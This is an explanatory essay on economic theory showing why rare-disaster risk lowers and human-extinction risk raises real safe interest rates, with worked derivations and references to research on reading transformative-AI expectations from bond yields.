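# Expected human extinction and rare-disaster risk as opposite influences on real interest rates

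## How expectations about the future enter a real interest rate

In standard economic models, the risk of a disaster that would wreck part of the economy raises the price of safe bonds and so lowers their interest rate, while the risk of human extinction lowers their price and raises the rate.

The opposite effects of expected extinction and rare-disaster risk on real interest rates follow from the same theory of why people save, which is much older than its application to artificial intelligence. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argued that long-term real interest rates can help forecast AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, because investors who expected either explosive growth or extinction would save less and so push rates up. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*,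 then examined how bond yields moved around the releases of new AI models.

### Bonds, yields and what makes a yield real

A bond is a borrower's promise to pay fixed sums on fixed dates. The simplest kind pays once. Suppose it pays $100 in ten years and investors will give $67.56 for it today. Money that grows by 4% a year turns $67.56 into $100 over ten years, so the bond's yield is 4%. If eager buyers drive the price up to $74.41, whoever buys at that price earns only 3%. The yield is just the price restated as a yearly rate of growth: for a price V and a single payment h years away,

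yield = (payment ÷ V)^(1/h) − 1.

A higher price therefore always means a lower yield.

The real interest rate is the yield in dollars minus expected inflation, so it measures how much more a saver expects to be able to buy. If the yield is 4% and people expect prices to rise by 2.5% a year, the saver expects to gain about 1.5% a year in goods. Nobody observes expected inflation directly, and Chow and colleagues complain that researchers often forecast it from past inflation. In September 2023, that method would have given 3.7% for the United States, when professional forecasters expected 2.7%. Any error in expected inflation causes an error of the same size in the estimated real rate.

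Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS, avoid most of this. The US government has issued them since 1997, now with terms of 5, 10 or 30 years. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)*, the government adjusts the principal (the sum it owes at the end) in line with consumer prices and pays a fixed percentage of the adjusted sum. If a bond has a principal of $1,000 and an interest rate of 1%, a 10% rise in consumer prices raises the principal to $1,100 and the yearly interest from $10 to $11, so both buy what they bought before. The yield on such a bond is therefore already a real one. It can be negative if buyers pay more for the bond, measured in goods, than they will get back.

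TIPS yields are an imperfect measure of real interest rates. TIPS are harder to sell quickly than ordinary Treasury bonds, and their yields include some compensation for uncertainty about future rates. The Treasury also never repays less than the original principal, which gives holders a little protection if prices fall. Chow and colleagues think these distortions are probably smaller than the errors from guessing at inflation, which seems fair for comparisons over long periods. The theory below concerns the safe rate, the real interest rate on a bond that is sure to pay what it promises. TIPS are close to such a bond, as long as one believes the US government will pay.

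### The saving condition

A person consumes C₀ this year and expects to consume C₁ next year. She can give up one unit of consumption this year, buy a safe bond, and get 1 + r units next year. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much she values a unit in each year.

Marginal utility is the extra well-being a person gets from one more unit of consumption, and it is higher when she is poor. Economists usually assume it equals C^(−γ), where C is her consumption and γ is her risk aversion, which determines how fast marginal utility rises as consumption falls. If her consumption halves, she values an extra unit four times as much as before when γ = 2, and sixteen times as much when γ = 4. She is also somewhat impatient and discounts future well-being at a rate ρ per year, so well-being next year counts for e^(−ρ) times as much as the same well-being now (about 0.99 times if ρ is 1%).

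Saving one more unit costs her C₀^(−γ) today. It brings her, on average over the futures she thinks possible, e^(−ρ)(1 + r) E[C₁^(−γ)], where E stands for an average weighted by probability. If the gain is larger than the cost she should save more. As she does, she gets poorer today and richer next year, so the cost of the next unit rises and the gain from it shrinks. She stops when the two are equal:

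C₀^(−γ) = e^(−ρ) (1 + r) E[C₁^(−γ)].

This is the Euler equation. A single saver takes the rate r as given and adjusts her saving to it. In the whole economy, at least if total consumption in each year is fixed, the rate adjusts instead, because every loan needs both a lender and a borrower. If everybody wants to save a little more at the current rate, buyers of bonds outnumber sellers and bid prices up, and yields fall until people no longer want to save more. If everybody wants to borrow more, they have to offer lenders better terms, and the rate rises. The rate is stable only when people, given the consumption they expect, want neither to save more nor to borrow more.

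Rearranging the Euler equation gives a more useful object. Define

M = e^(−ρ) (C₁ ÷ C₀)^(−γ).

The discount factor M is the value today of one unit of consumption in a given future state, before accounting for how likely that state is. It is zero in a state where nobody is alive to consume. The price of a safe bond that pays one unit next year is the probability-weighted average of M over all states, and 1 + r, where r is the real interest rate, is one divided by that price. Cochrane's graduate textbook *Asset Pricing* (2001) derives the theory of asset values from the idea that a price is an expected discounted payoff.

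Suppose that γ is 2, ρ is 1%, and consumption next year will be either 10% higher or 10% lower than today, with equal odds. In the good state the discount factor is 0.82. In the bad state it is 1.22, so a unit delivered then is worth more than a unit now. The bond's price is the average, 1.02, and its real yield is about −2%. People in this economy accept that loss in order to carry goods into a year in which they might be poor.

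Researchers who want to know what investors believe about the far future look at bonds before shares. A share price can rise because investors expect larger profits or because they discount those profits less, and researchers can't tell which from the price alone. A safe bond's payment is fixed, so a change in its price has to come from the discount factor, as Andrews and Farboodi point out.

### Growth and the Ramsey rule

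Leave uncertainty out for a moment, and let consumption grow at a known rate g. Taking logarithms of the Euler equation then gives

r = ρ + γg,

the Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey's work on saving in the 1920s. (Strictly, r and g here are continuously compounded rates, which hardly matters when they are small.) With ρ = 1%, γ = 2 and g = 1.5%, the safe rate is 1% + 2 × 1.5% = 4%. One point of the four pays people for their impatience. The other three are there because people who will be 1.5% richer next year value a unit of consumption then about 3% less than a unit now, and will not put one aside without compensation.

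Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, explains that people who expect to be richer spend more now, or even borrow against future income, which shrinks the supply of savings. The size of the effect on the rate depends on γ. Chow and colleagues note that economists usually choose values equivalent to a γ between 0.5 and 5, so one extra percentage point of expected growth could add between 0.5 and 5 percentage points to the rate. In their example, γ = 1 and ρ = 1%, so 1% growth implies a real rate of 2%, and 30% growth, their benchmark for an AI-driven explosion, implies a rate of 31%. With γ = 2, the rate at 30% growth would be 61%.

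A bond's yield depends on the discount factor over its whole term, so a belief about the 2040s does not directly affect the yield on a bond that matures in 2030. Suppose people expect growth of 1.5% a year for five years and 5% a year for the next five. With γ = 2 and ρ = 1%, the five-year yield is still 4%, but the ten-year yield is 7.5% because average growth over the decade is 3.25%.

Another advantage of long bonds is that monetary policy distorts their real yields less. Over a year or two, central banks can hold real rates above or below the level the Ramsey rule implies, because prices and wages take time to adjust. A rate that is too high then depresses spending and growth, so someone who compared short-term rates with growth might conclude that the rule has the wrong sign. Chow and colleagues therefore confine their tests to long horizons, where growth should drive rates and not the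 reverse.

### Uncertainty and precautionary saving

In the example where consumption rises or falls by 10%, average consumption next year equals today's. If consumption were certain to stay flat, the safe rate would be ρ, or 1%, but the uncertainty lowers it to −2%. A 10% fall in consumption raises marginal utility by more than a 10% rise lowers it, so uncertainty raises the average discount factor. People therefore try to save more than they would if the future were certain, which is called precautionary saving. Because everyone does this at once, the rate falls.

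If the logarithm of consumption growth follows a bell curve with average g and standard deviation σ, the effect has an exact form. The discount factor is then e raised to a normally distributed power, with average −ρ − γg and variance γ²σ². The expected value of such a quantity is e raised to the average plus half the variance. So the bond's price is e^(−ρ − γg + ½γ²σ²), and the safe rate is

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ².

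(In versions with ½γ(γ + 1)σ², g is average growth instead of the average growth of the logarithm. They are otherwise the same.) Gollier's *On the Underestimation of the Precautionary Effect in Discounting* describes the last two terms as a wealth effect and an opposing precautionary effect.

For ordinary fluctuations, the last term is tiny. With γ = 2 and σ = 2%, it lowers the rate by 0.08 percentage points, from 4% to 3.92%. Lowering the rate by a full percentage point would require a σ of about 7%. Gollier argues that economists set σ too low when they estimate it from a single country's history. Data from 190 countries between 1969 and 2010 show a much wider spread of outcomes and support a much lower rate. A bell curve also gives almost no probability to a sudden loss of, say, a quarter of all consumption, so the disaster models add such losses separately.

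In the formula, higher expected growth need not raise the safe rate, because σ may rise too. With γ = 2 and ρ = 1%, an increase in expected growth from 1.5% to 2.5% adds two percentage points to the rate. If σ also rises from 2% to 11%, the precautionary term subtracts about 2.3 points more than before, so the rate falls from 3.92% to 3.58%.

### What the model assumes

A bond's price equals the expected discount factor if there is no arbitrage, meaning that nobody can make a riskless profit from mispriced assets. Andrews and Farboodi stress that this result needs no assumption about who trades with whom. The step from the discount factor to total consumption is much less well supported.

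That step treats the economy as one representative person who consumes the average. This would be accurate if people could insure each other against every risk, but no one sells full cover against losing a career. In one benchmark case that Chow and colleagues review, personal risks of this sort lower the rate but do not change how it responds to growth, provided those risks do not move with the economy as a whole. The growth effect can reverse if the people who hold safe bonds lose out while others get rich. For example, in an economic model by Caleb Maresca, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe rate drops to near zero although growth rises from 2% to 11%.

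The model also treats well-being as a sum over years, with each year's contribution depending only on that year's consumption. If people cared only about how their consumption compared with their neighbours', growth that raised everyone's consumption equally would not change marginal utility or the real interest rate. A steady supply of new goods worth buying could have much the same effect.

Cochrane notes in *Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, the textbook's opening chapter, that γ alone sets people's dislike of risk, their dislike of uneven consumption over time, and the strength of their precautionary saving. More general utility functions loosen the link between the three. Without them, the model fits the data poorly. The high returns on shares seem to require a large γ, but Cochrane calculates elsewhere that with a γ of 25, one extra percentage point of growth would raise the safe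 rate by 25 points. Even a modest γ of 2 gives a rate of about 4%, while by Cochrane's figures the real interest rate in the United States averaged only about 1% over the second half of the twentieth century. The formula seems more useful for predicting the direction of a change in the rate than its level.

This reasoning also takes consumption as given, as though goods arrived each year in fixed amounts. In a real economy, people who want to save more can build factories, so part of the effect shows up as investment and future consumption rather than as a lower rate. The reasoning assumes, too, that people look ahead. The Minneapolis Fed economists whom Horwich interviewed doubt that many households connect a richer economy with being richer themselves, and the article reports no sign of precautionary saving in the United States. Household foresight may matter less for bond prices, though.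 Chow and colleagues point to a model in which consumers are entirely short-sighted but financial markets are not, and the rate still moves if bond traders see the change coming.

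## Theory: disasters that destroy part of output lower the safe rate

### A puzzle about shares and Rietz's answer

The growth formula predicts a safe rate well above the roughly 1% that American savers have earned, and its predictions for shares are even less accurate. In *The Equity Premium*, Mehra and Prescott (1985) compared a model of this kind with American returns between 1889 and 1978. Shares earned 6.98% a year after inflation, while short-term government debt earned 0.80%. The difference of 6.18 percentage points is the equity premium. With any γ up to 10 and a safe rate between 0 and 4%, their model could produce a premium of at most 0.35 points.

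American consumption was too smooth to explain a large premium on shares. Shares are risky in the relevant sense only if they lose value when people are poor, and annual consumption growth had a standard deviation of just 3.6%. For ordinary fluctuations, the premium is about γσ², where γ is risk aversion. With γ = 4 and σ = 2%, the premium is 0.16 points. A premium of 7 points would require a γ of 175, but nobody behaves as if they were that averse to risk.

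*The Equity Risk Premium* (Rietz, 1988) adds a rare crash to the model. In almost every year, consumption grows a little faster or slower than average, but very occasionally it collapses. Normal growth resumes the next year without making up the loss. Shares do very badly in the crash, so people demand a high average return for holding them. A safe bond still pays in full in the crash, when its owner most needs the money, so people will hold it for almost no return. Since the crash is rare, a century of data may not contain one, and shares will then seem to return more than their risk justifies.

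These are some of the combinations with which Rietz came close to the American averages:

| Fall in output | Chance per year | Risk aversion (γ) | Safe rate | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.4% | 8.85 | 0.84% | 6.49% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 6.75 | 0.88% | 6.34% |
| 50% | 0.3% | 5.30 | 0.89% | 6.15% |
| about 98% | 0.1% | 1.05 | 0.86% | 6.38% |

After the crash in the last row, consumption would need 255 years of average growth to recover. Even this near-total loss of consumption makes safe bonds more valuable, because people are still alive to collect the payment and need it badly.

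In their reply to Rietz, *The equity risk premium: A solution?* (1988), Mehra and Prescott objected mainly that his crashes were implausibly large. Even with γ close to 10, Rietz needed about a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of losing a quarter of all consumption, and the United States had seen nothing like that in a century of records. In the Great Depression, consumption per person fell by 22% over four years. They also objected that real interest rates had not followed the changing risk of depression and war. They thought that for Rietz's explanation to be taken seriously, someone had to identify the disasters and measure how likely they were.

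### Counting the disasters

Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, looked beyond the United States. He used a century of data for 35 countries to list every fall of at least 15% in output per person, adding up the losses over each war or depression. He left out five slumps that followed the world wars, because output fell mainly as governments stopped buying weapons, and consumers were mostly no poorer.

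That left 60 disasters in 3,500 country-years, a probability of 1.7% a year. Eighteen came in the Second World War, sixteen in the Great Depression and thirteen around the First World War. The losses ranged from 15% to 64% of output, with a mean of 29%. Twenty-four were at least 30%, and ten of those were at least 45%. Austria lost 58% at the end of the Second World War and the Philippines lost 59% during it, which makes Rietz's crash plausible.

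This answers the objection about size only if all these countries faced the same disaster risk. An American investor in 2006 might reasonably have thought the United States safer than Austria was in 1913, but an Austrian in 1913 might just as reasonably have thought Austria safe. Barro also notes that counting only the three worldwide shocks gives a hazard of 3% a year, with a smaller average loss because many countries got through them without a disaster.

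### The disaster term

Suppose that with probability p in a given year, consumption falls by a share b, on top of its ordinary growth. Because marginal utility is C^(−γ), this fall multiplies the discount factor by (1 − b)^(−γ). In all other years the multiplier is 1. The price of a safe one-year bond, which is the average discount factor, becomes

e^(−ρ − γg + ½γ²σ²) × [1 − p + p E[(1 − b)^(−γ)]],

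where g is now growth in years without a disaster and the second E averages over the possible sizes of the loss. The square bracket equals 1 + p(E[(1 − b)^(−γ)] − 1). For a small x, the logarithm of 1 + x is close to x, so the safe rate is

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ² − p(E[(1 − b)^(−γ)] − 1).

The formula is exact if one makes the periods very short, as Barro does. The last term is the disaster term. A number between 0 and 1 raised to a negative power is greater than 1, so this term lowers the safe rate whatever the size of the loss.

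Take p = 1.7%, b = 0.29 and γ = 4:

1. After the disaster, people have 71% of their former consumption.
2. The multiplier is 0.71^(−4) = 3.94, so they value an extra unit almost four times as much as they would have.
3. The excess over a normal year is 3.94 − 1 = 2.94.
4. Multiplying by the hazard gives 0.017 × 2.94 = 0.050.

So the safe rate is about 5 percentage points lower than it would be without the risk. With γ = 2, the multiplier is only 1.98 and the rate falls by 1.7 points. That would lower the rate in the earlier example with ordinary fluctuations from 3.92% to about 2.25%.

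The risk lowers the safe rate by 5 points, even though it reduces consumption by an average of only half a percent a year (a 1.7% chance of losing 29%). A certain loss of half a percent every year would slow growth and, under the Ramsey rule, lower the rate by 2 points. The other 3 points come from precautionary saving. People are averse to losing so much at once, so they bid up the price of assets that pay out when a disaster happens.

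### Why the worst cases dominate

The calculation used the mean loss, but variation in the size of disasters makes the effect larger. Suppose half of them destroy 15% of consumption and half destroy 43%, so the mean is still 29%. The multipliers are 1.92 and 9.47, which average 5.69, so the safe rate falls by 8 points instead of 5. Marginal utility rises at an increasing rate as consumption falls, so the larger disasters raise the average multiplier by more than the smaller ones reduce it.

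Putting all 60 of Barro's losses into the formula gives an average multiplier of 7.7 and lowers the safe rate by 11.4 percentage points. Nearly three quarters of that fall comes from the ten losses of 45% or more. Germany and Greece, which each lost 64% around the Second World War, together account for 29% of the fall.

Unfortunately, the worst disasters also have the worst statistics. Barro had relied on figures compiled by the economic historian Angus Maddison. *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (Barro and Ursúa 2008) found that Maddison had drawn a straight line through German output for 1944 to 1946, and that his wartime figures for Greece did not match the works he cited. Another problem is that the theory is about consumption, which can fall by much more or much less than output. In *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Ursúa 2011), German output falls by 74% but consumption by only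 41%. With γ = 4, a 41% loss has a multiplier of 8, compared with 60 for the 64% loss in Barro's original list. The newer data also include Russia, where consumption fell by 71% during the First World War, the revolution and the civil war. That loss has a multiplier of 141, so it affects the average as much as 48 disasters of 29% would.

Another approach is to fit a curve to the tail. Let z = 1/(1 − b), the ratio of normal consumption to consumption after the disaster, so that a loss of half gives z = 2. Barro and Ursua report work by Barro and Tao Jin in which the density of large disasters falls off as z^(−(α+1)), with an estimated α of 4.2 for consumption and 3.5 for output. The disaster term depends on the average of z^γ, which is finite under such a curve only if γ is smaller than α. With γ = 4, the average is finite for the consumption estimate, but only by a small margin. It is infinite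 for the output estimate, which would mean that no price is too high for a bond that is sure to pay. The standard errors are about 1, so the data do not clearly show whether α is above or below 4.

Disaster risk lowers the safe rate as long as there are survivors who can collect on their safe assets, but the size of the effect depends on a few poorly measured catastrophes and on others that have never happened.

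### Flight to safety, and bonds that are not safe

In a crisis, investors often sell shares and buy government bonds, which pushes bond yields down. In the model, this flight to safety is an increase in p, which lowers the safe rate even if no disaster occurs. In the worked case, each extra percentage point of hazard lowers the safe rate by 2.9 points. In Barro's main calibration, which uses the whole list of losses, an increase in the hazard from 1.7% to 2.5% lowers the expected return on government bills from 3.5% to −0.7%.

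Government bills are not always safe, however. During the Great Depression, their real return averaged 7.5% a year in the eight countries for which Barro had data, while shares lost about 15% a year. But the average real return on bills was −9% a year in the First World War and −18% in the Second. Governments rarely refused to pay, but mostly let inflation reduce the real value of the debt.

Barro judged that 25 of the 60 disasters involved a partial default of this sort, so he gave bills a 40% chance of defaulting in a disaster. He assumed that a defaulting bill loses the same share b as the economy. If a bond pays only a share R of its promise in a disaster, the multiplier on its payment falls from (1 − b)^(−γ) to R × (1 − b)^(−γ). In the worked case, R averages 1 − 0.4 × 0.29 = 0.884. The multiplier drops from 3.94 to 3.48, so disaster risk lowers the bond's yield by 4.2 percentage points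 instead of 5.

The difference is larger with the full list of losses, because the default is worst when people most need the money. Barro's parameters (ρ = 3%, γ = 4, growth of 2.5% and σ = 2%) give a safe rate of 12.7% without disasters. Adding the 60 disasters lowers it to about 1.3% for a bond that is sure to pay. The expected return on his risky bills is 3.5%.

Strictly, only the 1.3% is a safe rate as defined here. The distinction also matters for TIPS, which protect holders against default by inflation but not against a government that stops paying, as the Bolsheviks did in 1918. The risk of disaster would raise a bond's yield only if investors expected to recover very little. If a disaster destroyed 29% of output and γ = 4, they would have to expect to get back less than about a quarter of what the bond promised.

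### More data and different preferences

Barro and Ursúa's larger data set contains more disasters, partly because they lowered the threshold to a loss of 10%. They found 95 consumption crises in 24 countries and 152 output crises in 36 countries since 1870. The hazard is about 3.5% a year, twice Barro's earlier figure, but the mean loss is only 21–22%. The higher hazard and smaller loss have roughly offsetting effects on the safe rate. With b = 0.22 and the γ of 3.5 that they need to match the equity premium, the simple formula again gives a fall of about 5 points. Their results hold up under several changes of assumption but not when wars are excluded, because peacetime slumps alone are too mild.

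A more serious problem is that the simple model predicts higher share prices when disasters become more likely, whereas share prices fall in a flight to safety. In Barro's calibration, raising the disaster hazard from 1.7% to 2.5% increases the ratio of share prices to earnings from 19.6 to 37. This happens because people become so eager to save that they bid up the price of every asset, including those the disaster would hit.

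The cause is that γ sets both people's dislike of risk and their dislike of uneven consumption. Preferences named after Epstein, Zin and Weil separate the two. They add a parameter ψ, the willingness to shift consumption over time, which the simple model forces to equal 1/γ. If the odds are the same every year, the disaster term becomes

−p(E[(1 − b)^(−γ)] − 1) + p × (γ − 1/ψ)/(γ − 1) × (E[(1 − b)^(1−γ)] − 1).

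The first part is the old term. The second is positive when γ is greater than 1 and ψ is greater than 1/γ, so it offsets some of the fall in the safe rate. Someone with a high ψ will accept a poorer future and saves mainly as insurance. In the worked case, with γ = 4, the safe rate falls by 5 percentage points in the simple model, where ψ = 0.25, by 1.9 points with ψ = 1, and by 1.4 with ψ = 2. With Barro's whole list of losses and ψ = 2, it falls by 5.3 points instead of 11.4. For γ above 1, the second part never outweighs the first, so disaster risk still lowers the safe rate.

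These preferences also solve much of the problem with the level of the rate, because growth now adds g/ψ to it instead of γg. With ρ = 1%, growth of 1.5%, ψ = 2 and the single disaster of the worked case, the safe rate is about 0.2%. If ψ is greater than 1, a higher hazard also lowers share prices, which fall in real crises too. Economists disagree about whether ψ is that high, and some estimates put it well below 1.

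Allowing investment has a similar effect. Barro also works out an economy in which people can turn output into new capital at a fixed price and disasters destroy part of the capital. The productivity of capital then determines its return, and the disaster term in the safe rate shrinks to −p E[b(1 − b)^(−γ)]. This lowers the safe rate by 1.9 points in the worked case, the same as with ψ = 1. The rest of the extra saving goes into investment. Since real economies are somewhere between a fixed stock of capital and one that can expand freely, 5 points is probably too high even if the hazard and the losses are right.

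### Hazards that change and disasters that heal

If the probability of disaster is constant, the safe rate never changes and share prices move far too little. In Barro's model, share returns have a standard deviation of about 5% a year, compared with 23% in the data. He estimated that the probability would have to vary by about a third of a percentage point from year to year to produce realistic swings in share prices. The expected return on bills would then vary by 1.8 points a year, which matches the size of the unpredictable movements in real bill returns since 1880.

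Xavier Gabaix (2012) and Jessica Wachter (2013) built full models on this idea. In Wachter's model, the probability of a disaster varies over time. Gabaix also lets the damage investors expect to each asset vary, and in his model inflation can jump in a disaster, which makes long-term bonds with fixed dollar payments risky. In models like these, the safe rate falls when investors become more afraid of a disaster and recovers when their fear fades, even if no disaster occurs.

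When people expect the hazard to change over time, its effect on a safe bond's yield depends on the bond's maturity. Suppose the hazard jumps by one percentage point and everybody expects the increase to halve every five years. With the losses and risk aversion of the worked case, the one-year safe yield falls by 2.7 points but the ten-year yield falls by only 1.6, because the ten-year bond also covers later years, when the hazard is expected to be lower. A scare that people expect to end within months should barely move long yields. A danger that they expect to grow should move long yields more than short ones.

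Disasters also unfold over years, and countries partly recover from them. Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues estimated how consumption behaves during and after disasters in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, using more than a century of data for 24 countries. On average, consumption falls by about 30% over six years, then recovers about half of the loss. According to the published version, the resulting equity premium is sizable but much smaller than in simpler models.

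Recovery after a disaster weakens the effect on the yields of long-maturity safe bonds. With γ = 4 and a hazard of 1.7%, a permanent loss of 30% would lower the safe rate by 5.4 percentage points. If half of the loss has been recovered by the time the bond pays, survivors are only 15% poorer than they would have been, and the same hazard would lower the yield by 1.6 percentage points.

If the 30% loss takes six years to build up, a one-year bond bought just before the disaster matures when consumption is only about 6% down. In the simple model, the hazard then lowers the one-year rate by only half a point. Short-term rates would fall much further once the disaster has begun and people expect several more bad years. They should rise again once people expect a recovery, just as rapid growth normally raises them. This pattern is less clear-cut with preferences that separate γ from ψ, because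 bad news about later years can immediately make a payment more valuable.

### What option prices imply

All the estimates so far come from the history of output and consumption. David Backus, Mikhail Chernov and Ian Martin (2011) instead estimated the risk of disaster from the prices of put options on a share index. A put pays its owner if the index falls below a set level, so it insures against a crash. They compared the prices of puts that pay after small falls with those that pay only after very large ones, and used a model of how much investors fear crashes to infer how likely investors think crashes of different sizes are. They then translated the implied crashes in share prices into falls in consumption, and found smaller and more frequent drops than in the international data. Puts against enormous crashes were too cheap, relative to the others, to fit a model like Barro's.

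This would make the disaster term smaller. With γ = 4 and an expected loss of half a percent of consumption a year, losses of 29% with a hazard of 1.7% lower the safe rate by 5 points. Losses of 5% with a hazard of nearly 10% have the same expected loss but lower the safe rate by only 2.2 points.

Those who argue that disasters are large reply that the test assumed a constant hazard. If the hazard varies, share prices can drop sharply because people become more afraid, even if consumption does not fall. Puts that pay after moderate falls are then valuable too, so their prices are no longer evidence that disasters are small. Sang Byung Seo and Wachter showed that a model with a varying hazard, calibrated to the large falls in consumption in the international data, can reproduce the main patterns in option prices. The survey *Disaster Risk and its Implications for Asset Pricing* lists the higher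 relative price of insurance against large falls among the facts that disaster models can explain.

This reply seems right but limited. Option prices are consistent with large disasters but do not confirm them, because a model in which the disaster risk changes over time can fit a wider range of prices. Anyone who infers a probability of disaster from a change in bond yields still has to assume how large the disaster would be.

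### A recent calibration

Meyerheim (2025), in *Rare Disasters, Tail Aversion, and Asset Pricing Puzzles*, models investors who dread the worst outcomes more than ordinary risk aversion implies. They value assets as if bad outcomes were more likely than they are, with the largest exaggeration for the worst ones. Combined with rare disasters, this aversion produces a realistic equity premium and a low safe rate with only very modest ordinary risk aversion.

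According to 190researchblog's summary of the results in *The Market Prices Disasters as 1‑in‑8*, asset prices look as though a major disaster had a 13% chance of happening each year, about eight times the historical 1.7%. The 13% is the probability that someone indifferent to risk would have to believe in to pay the same prices, not necessarily the probability that investors believe in.

The simple model gives the same probability without any special fear of disasters. It multiplies the hazard by the average multiplier, which for Barro's 60 disasters with γ = 4 gives 1.7% × 7.7, or 13%. The price of a safe bond depends on the product of the hazard and the fear, so we can't infer either one from the price alone. A low safe rate could come from fairly strong risk aversion of the usual kind, from mild risk aversion with an extra fear of catastrophe, or from a belief that disasters are more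 likely than they were in the twentieth century.

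## Theory: a chance of extinction raises the safe rate

The disasters in the last section left survivors who were poorer and therefore valued a bond's payment more, which made the discount factor unusually large. Extinction leaves nobody to value the payment, so the discount factor is zero, and a chance of extinction raises the safe rate instead of lowering it.

### The extinction term

Let δ be the extinction hazard, the chance that everyone dies in a given year. The chance of survival is then 1 − δ. (The 2023 draft by Chow and colleagues describes δ as the probability of death but uses it in the equation as the probability of survival. Here it always means death.) Saving one more unit still costs a person C₀^(−γ) today, but it now brings her something only if humanity survives. The saving condition becomes

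C₀^(−γ) = e^(−ρ) (1 − δ) (1 + r) E[C₁^(−γ)],

where E averages only over futures with people in them. When δ rises, the right-hand side shrinks, and at the old rate people would rather spend than save. Bond prices therefore fall until people are willing to hold the bonds after all. Taking logarithms as before gives

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ² − ln(1 − δ).

When the annual extinction hazard δ is small, −ln(1 − δ) is almost exactly δ, so the safe rate rises one for one with the hazard. A hazard of 1% a year raises a 4% rate to about 5%.

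The disaster term gives the same answer. It is −p × (multiplier − 1), where the multiplier is how many times as much people value a payment if the disaster happens. If the disaster kills everyone, the multiplier is zero, so the term is −p × (0 − 1) = p.

In the January 2023 forum post that began this debate, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give an extreme example. Someone thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and otherwise expects the same income as now. If she can borrow $10 at no interest, she expects to repay only $5 on average, so she should borrow. She becomes indifferent only at an interest rate of 100%, when she would owe $20 with a probability of one half. (In the continuously compounded terms of the formula, that is 69%.)

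An extinction hazard, δ, of 1.7% raises the rate by 1.7 percentage points whatever the level of risk aversion, γ, whereas the effect of a partial disaster depends heavily on γ and on the size of the loss. However, δ enters the formula in the same way as impatience, ρ, so nobody can tell from a single yield how much of it comes from fear of extinction. Only changes over time, or differences between maturities, could show that.

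The higher yield only compensates investors for the chance of extinction. A bond that returns 5.05% with a probability of 99%, and pays nothing otherwise, has an expected return of 4%. But people can compute average returns only if extinction hasn't happened, so their records include only the good outcomes. If investors had feared extinction throughout the twentieth century, the recorded returns on all assets would overstate the returns they had expected.

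### The effect on long bonds

Suppose people think there is a 20% chance of extinction before a bond matures. If that chance is unrelated to how rich survivors will be, the bond is worth 20% less today, whatever its term. The yield rises more on a shorter bond because the loss is spread over fewer years. At a continuously compounded rate of 4%, a promise of $100 in 30 years costs $30.12. Taking off 20% lowers the price to $24.10 and raises the yield to 4.74%, an increase of 0.74 percentage points. For a promise of $100 in ten years, the price falls from $67.03 to $53.63 and the yield rises to 6.23%, an increase of about 2.2 points.

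In general, a chance q of extinction within h years adds −ln(1 − q) ÷ h to the yield:

| Chance of extinction before the bond matures | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 points | 0.03 points |
| 5% | 0.51 points | 0.17 points |
| 10% | 1.05 points | 0.35 points |
| 20% | 2.23 points | 0.74 points |
| 50% | 6.93 points | 2.31 points |

The effect on yields also depends on when the risk occurs. If the whole 20% chance of extinction lies between the tenth and the twentieth year, the 10-year yield does not change, the 20-year yield rises by 1.1 points and the 30-year yield by 0.74. Yields would then be highest on bonds that mature just as the danger ends.

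These effects are fairly small. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. If bond traders took that to mean a 10% chance of extinction within 30 years, the 30-year real yield would rise by about a third of a percentage point. It rose by two percentage points in 2022 alone, which Chow and colleagues attribute mostly to inflation, war and tighter monetary policy. A fairly alarming belief about extinction could easily go unnoticed among movements of that size.

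### Deaths that people can insure against

Economists first worked out this theory for the death of one person. Menahem Yaari showed in 1965 that someone who doesn't care what happens to her money after she dies discounts the future by her chance of dying as well as by her impatience. He also showed that insurance can cancel this effect.

Someone who can buy an annuity on fair terms has no reason to save less because she might die, so the safe rate need not rise to keep her saving. Suppose 1,000 people create an annuity by each putting $100 into a fund that earns 1% and agreeing that only those still alive after a year will share it. If 2% of them die, the 980 survivors divide $101,000 and get about $103.06 each, a return about two points higher than the fund's. The higher return offsets each member's 2% chance of dying before she is paid. In the saving condition, a survival probability of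 0.98 multiplies a return of 1.01 ÷ 0.98, and the two 0.98s cancel.

Olivier Blanchard built a model of a whole economy around this idea in 1985. The people in it face the same chance of death every year, however old they are, and insurers pay them a yearly sum in proportion to their wealth in return for keeping that wealth when they die. Mortality then has no effect on how each person spreads her consumption over her life. (It still affects the economy's interest rate, because new people are born without any wealth.)

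No fund can do the same for extinction. If humanity survives the year, nobody has died of extinction, so there is no forfeited money to share and every member gets $101. If it doesn't, nobody collects. Savers can't get the extra return from an insurer, so they will hold the bond only if the bond itself pays it.

In practice, few people put most of their wealth into annuities, so their own mortality probably affects how much they save. That makes studies of saving among people who expect to die early somewhat relevant to extinction risk.

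### Deaths that descendants survive

One objection is that many people save for their children as well as themselves. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) extends Blanchard's model to include both individual death and human extinction. It compares a selfish person with a family line that cares equally about all its future members.

A selfish person's discount rate is the sum of her own chance of dying and the extinction hazard, because she has no reason to distinguish between the two risks. For a family line, births make up for individual deaths. If each generation exactly replaces the last, only the extinction hazard remains in the family's discount rate.

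Suppose the death rate is 1.25% a year, which gives an average lifespan of about 80 years, and the extinction hazard is 0.1% a year. The selfish person discounts the future at 1.35% a year and the family at 0.1%. If the extinction hazard rises to 1.1%, both discount rates rise by one percentage point, to 2.35% and 1.1%. People who care about their descendants are more patient to begin with, so the same increase is proportionally much larger for them and changes their plans far more.

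The same holds if people care about average well-being rather than the total, or if they value their descendants only as carriers of their genes. In the genetic case, each child carries about half of a parent's genes, so reproduction partly offsets an individual's death but does not offset extinction at all.

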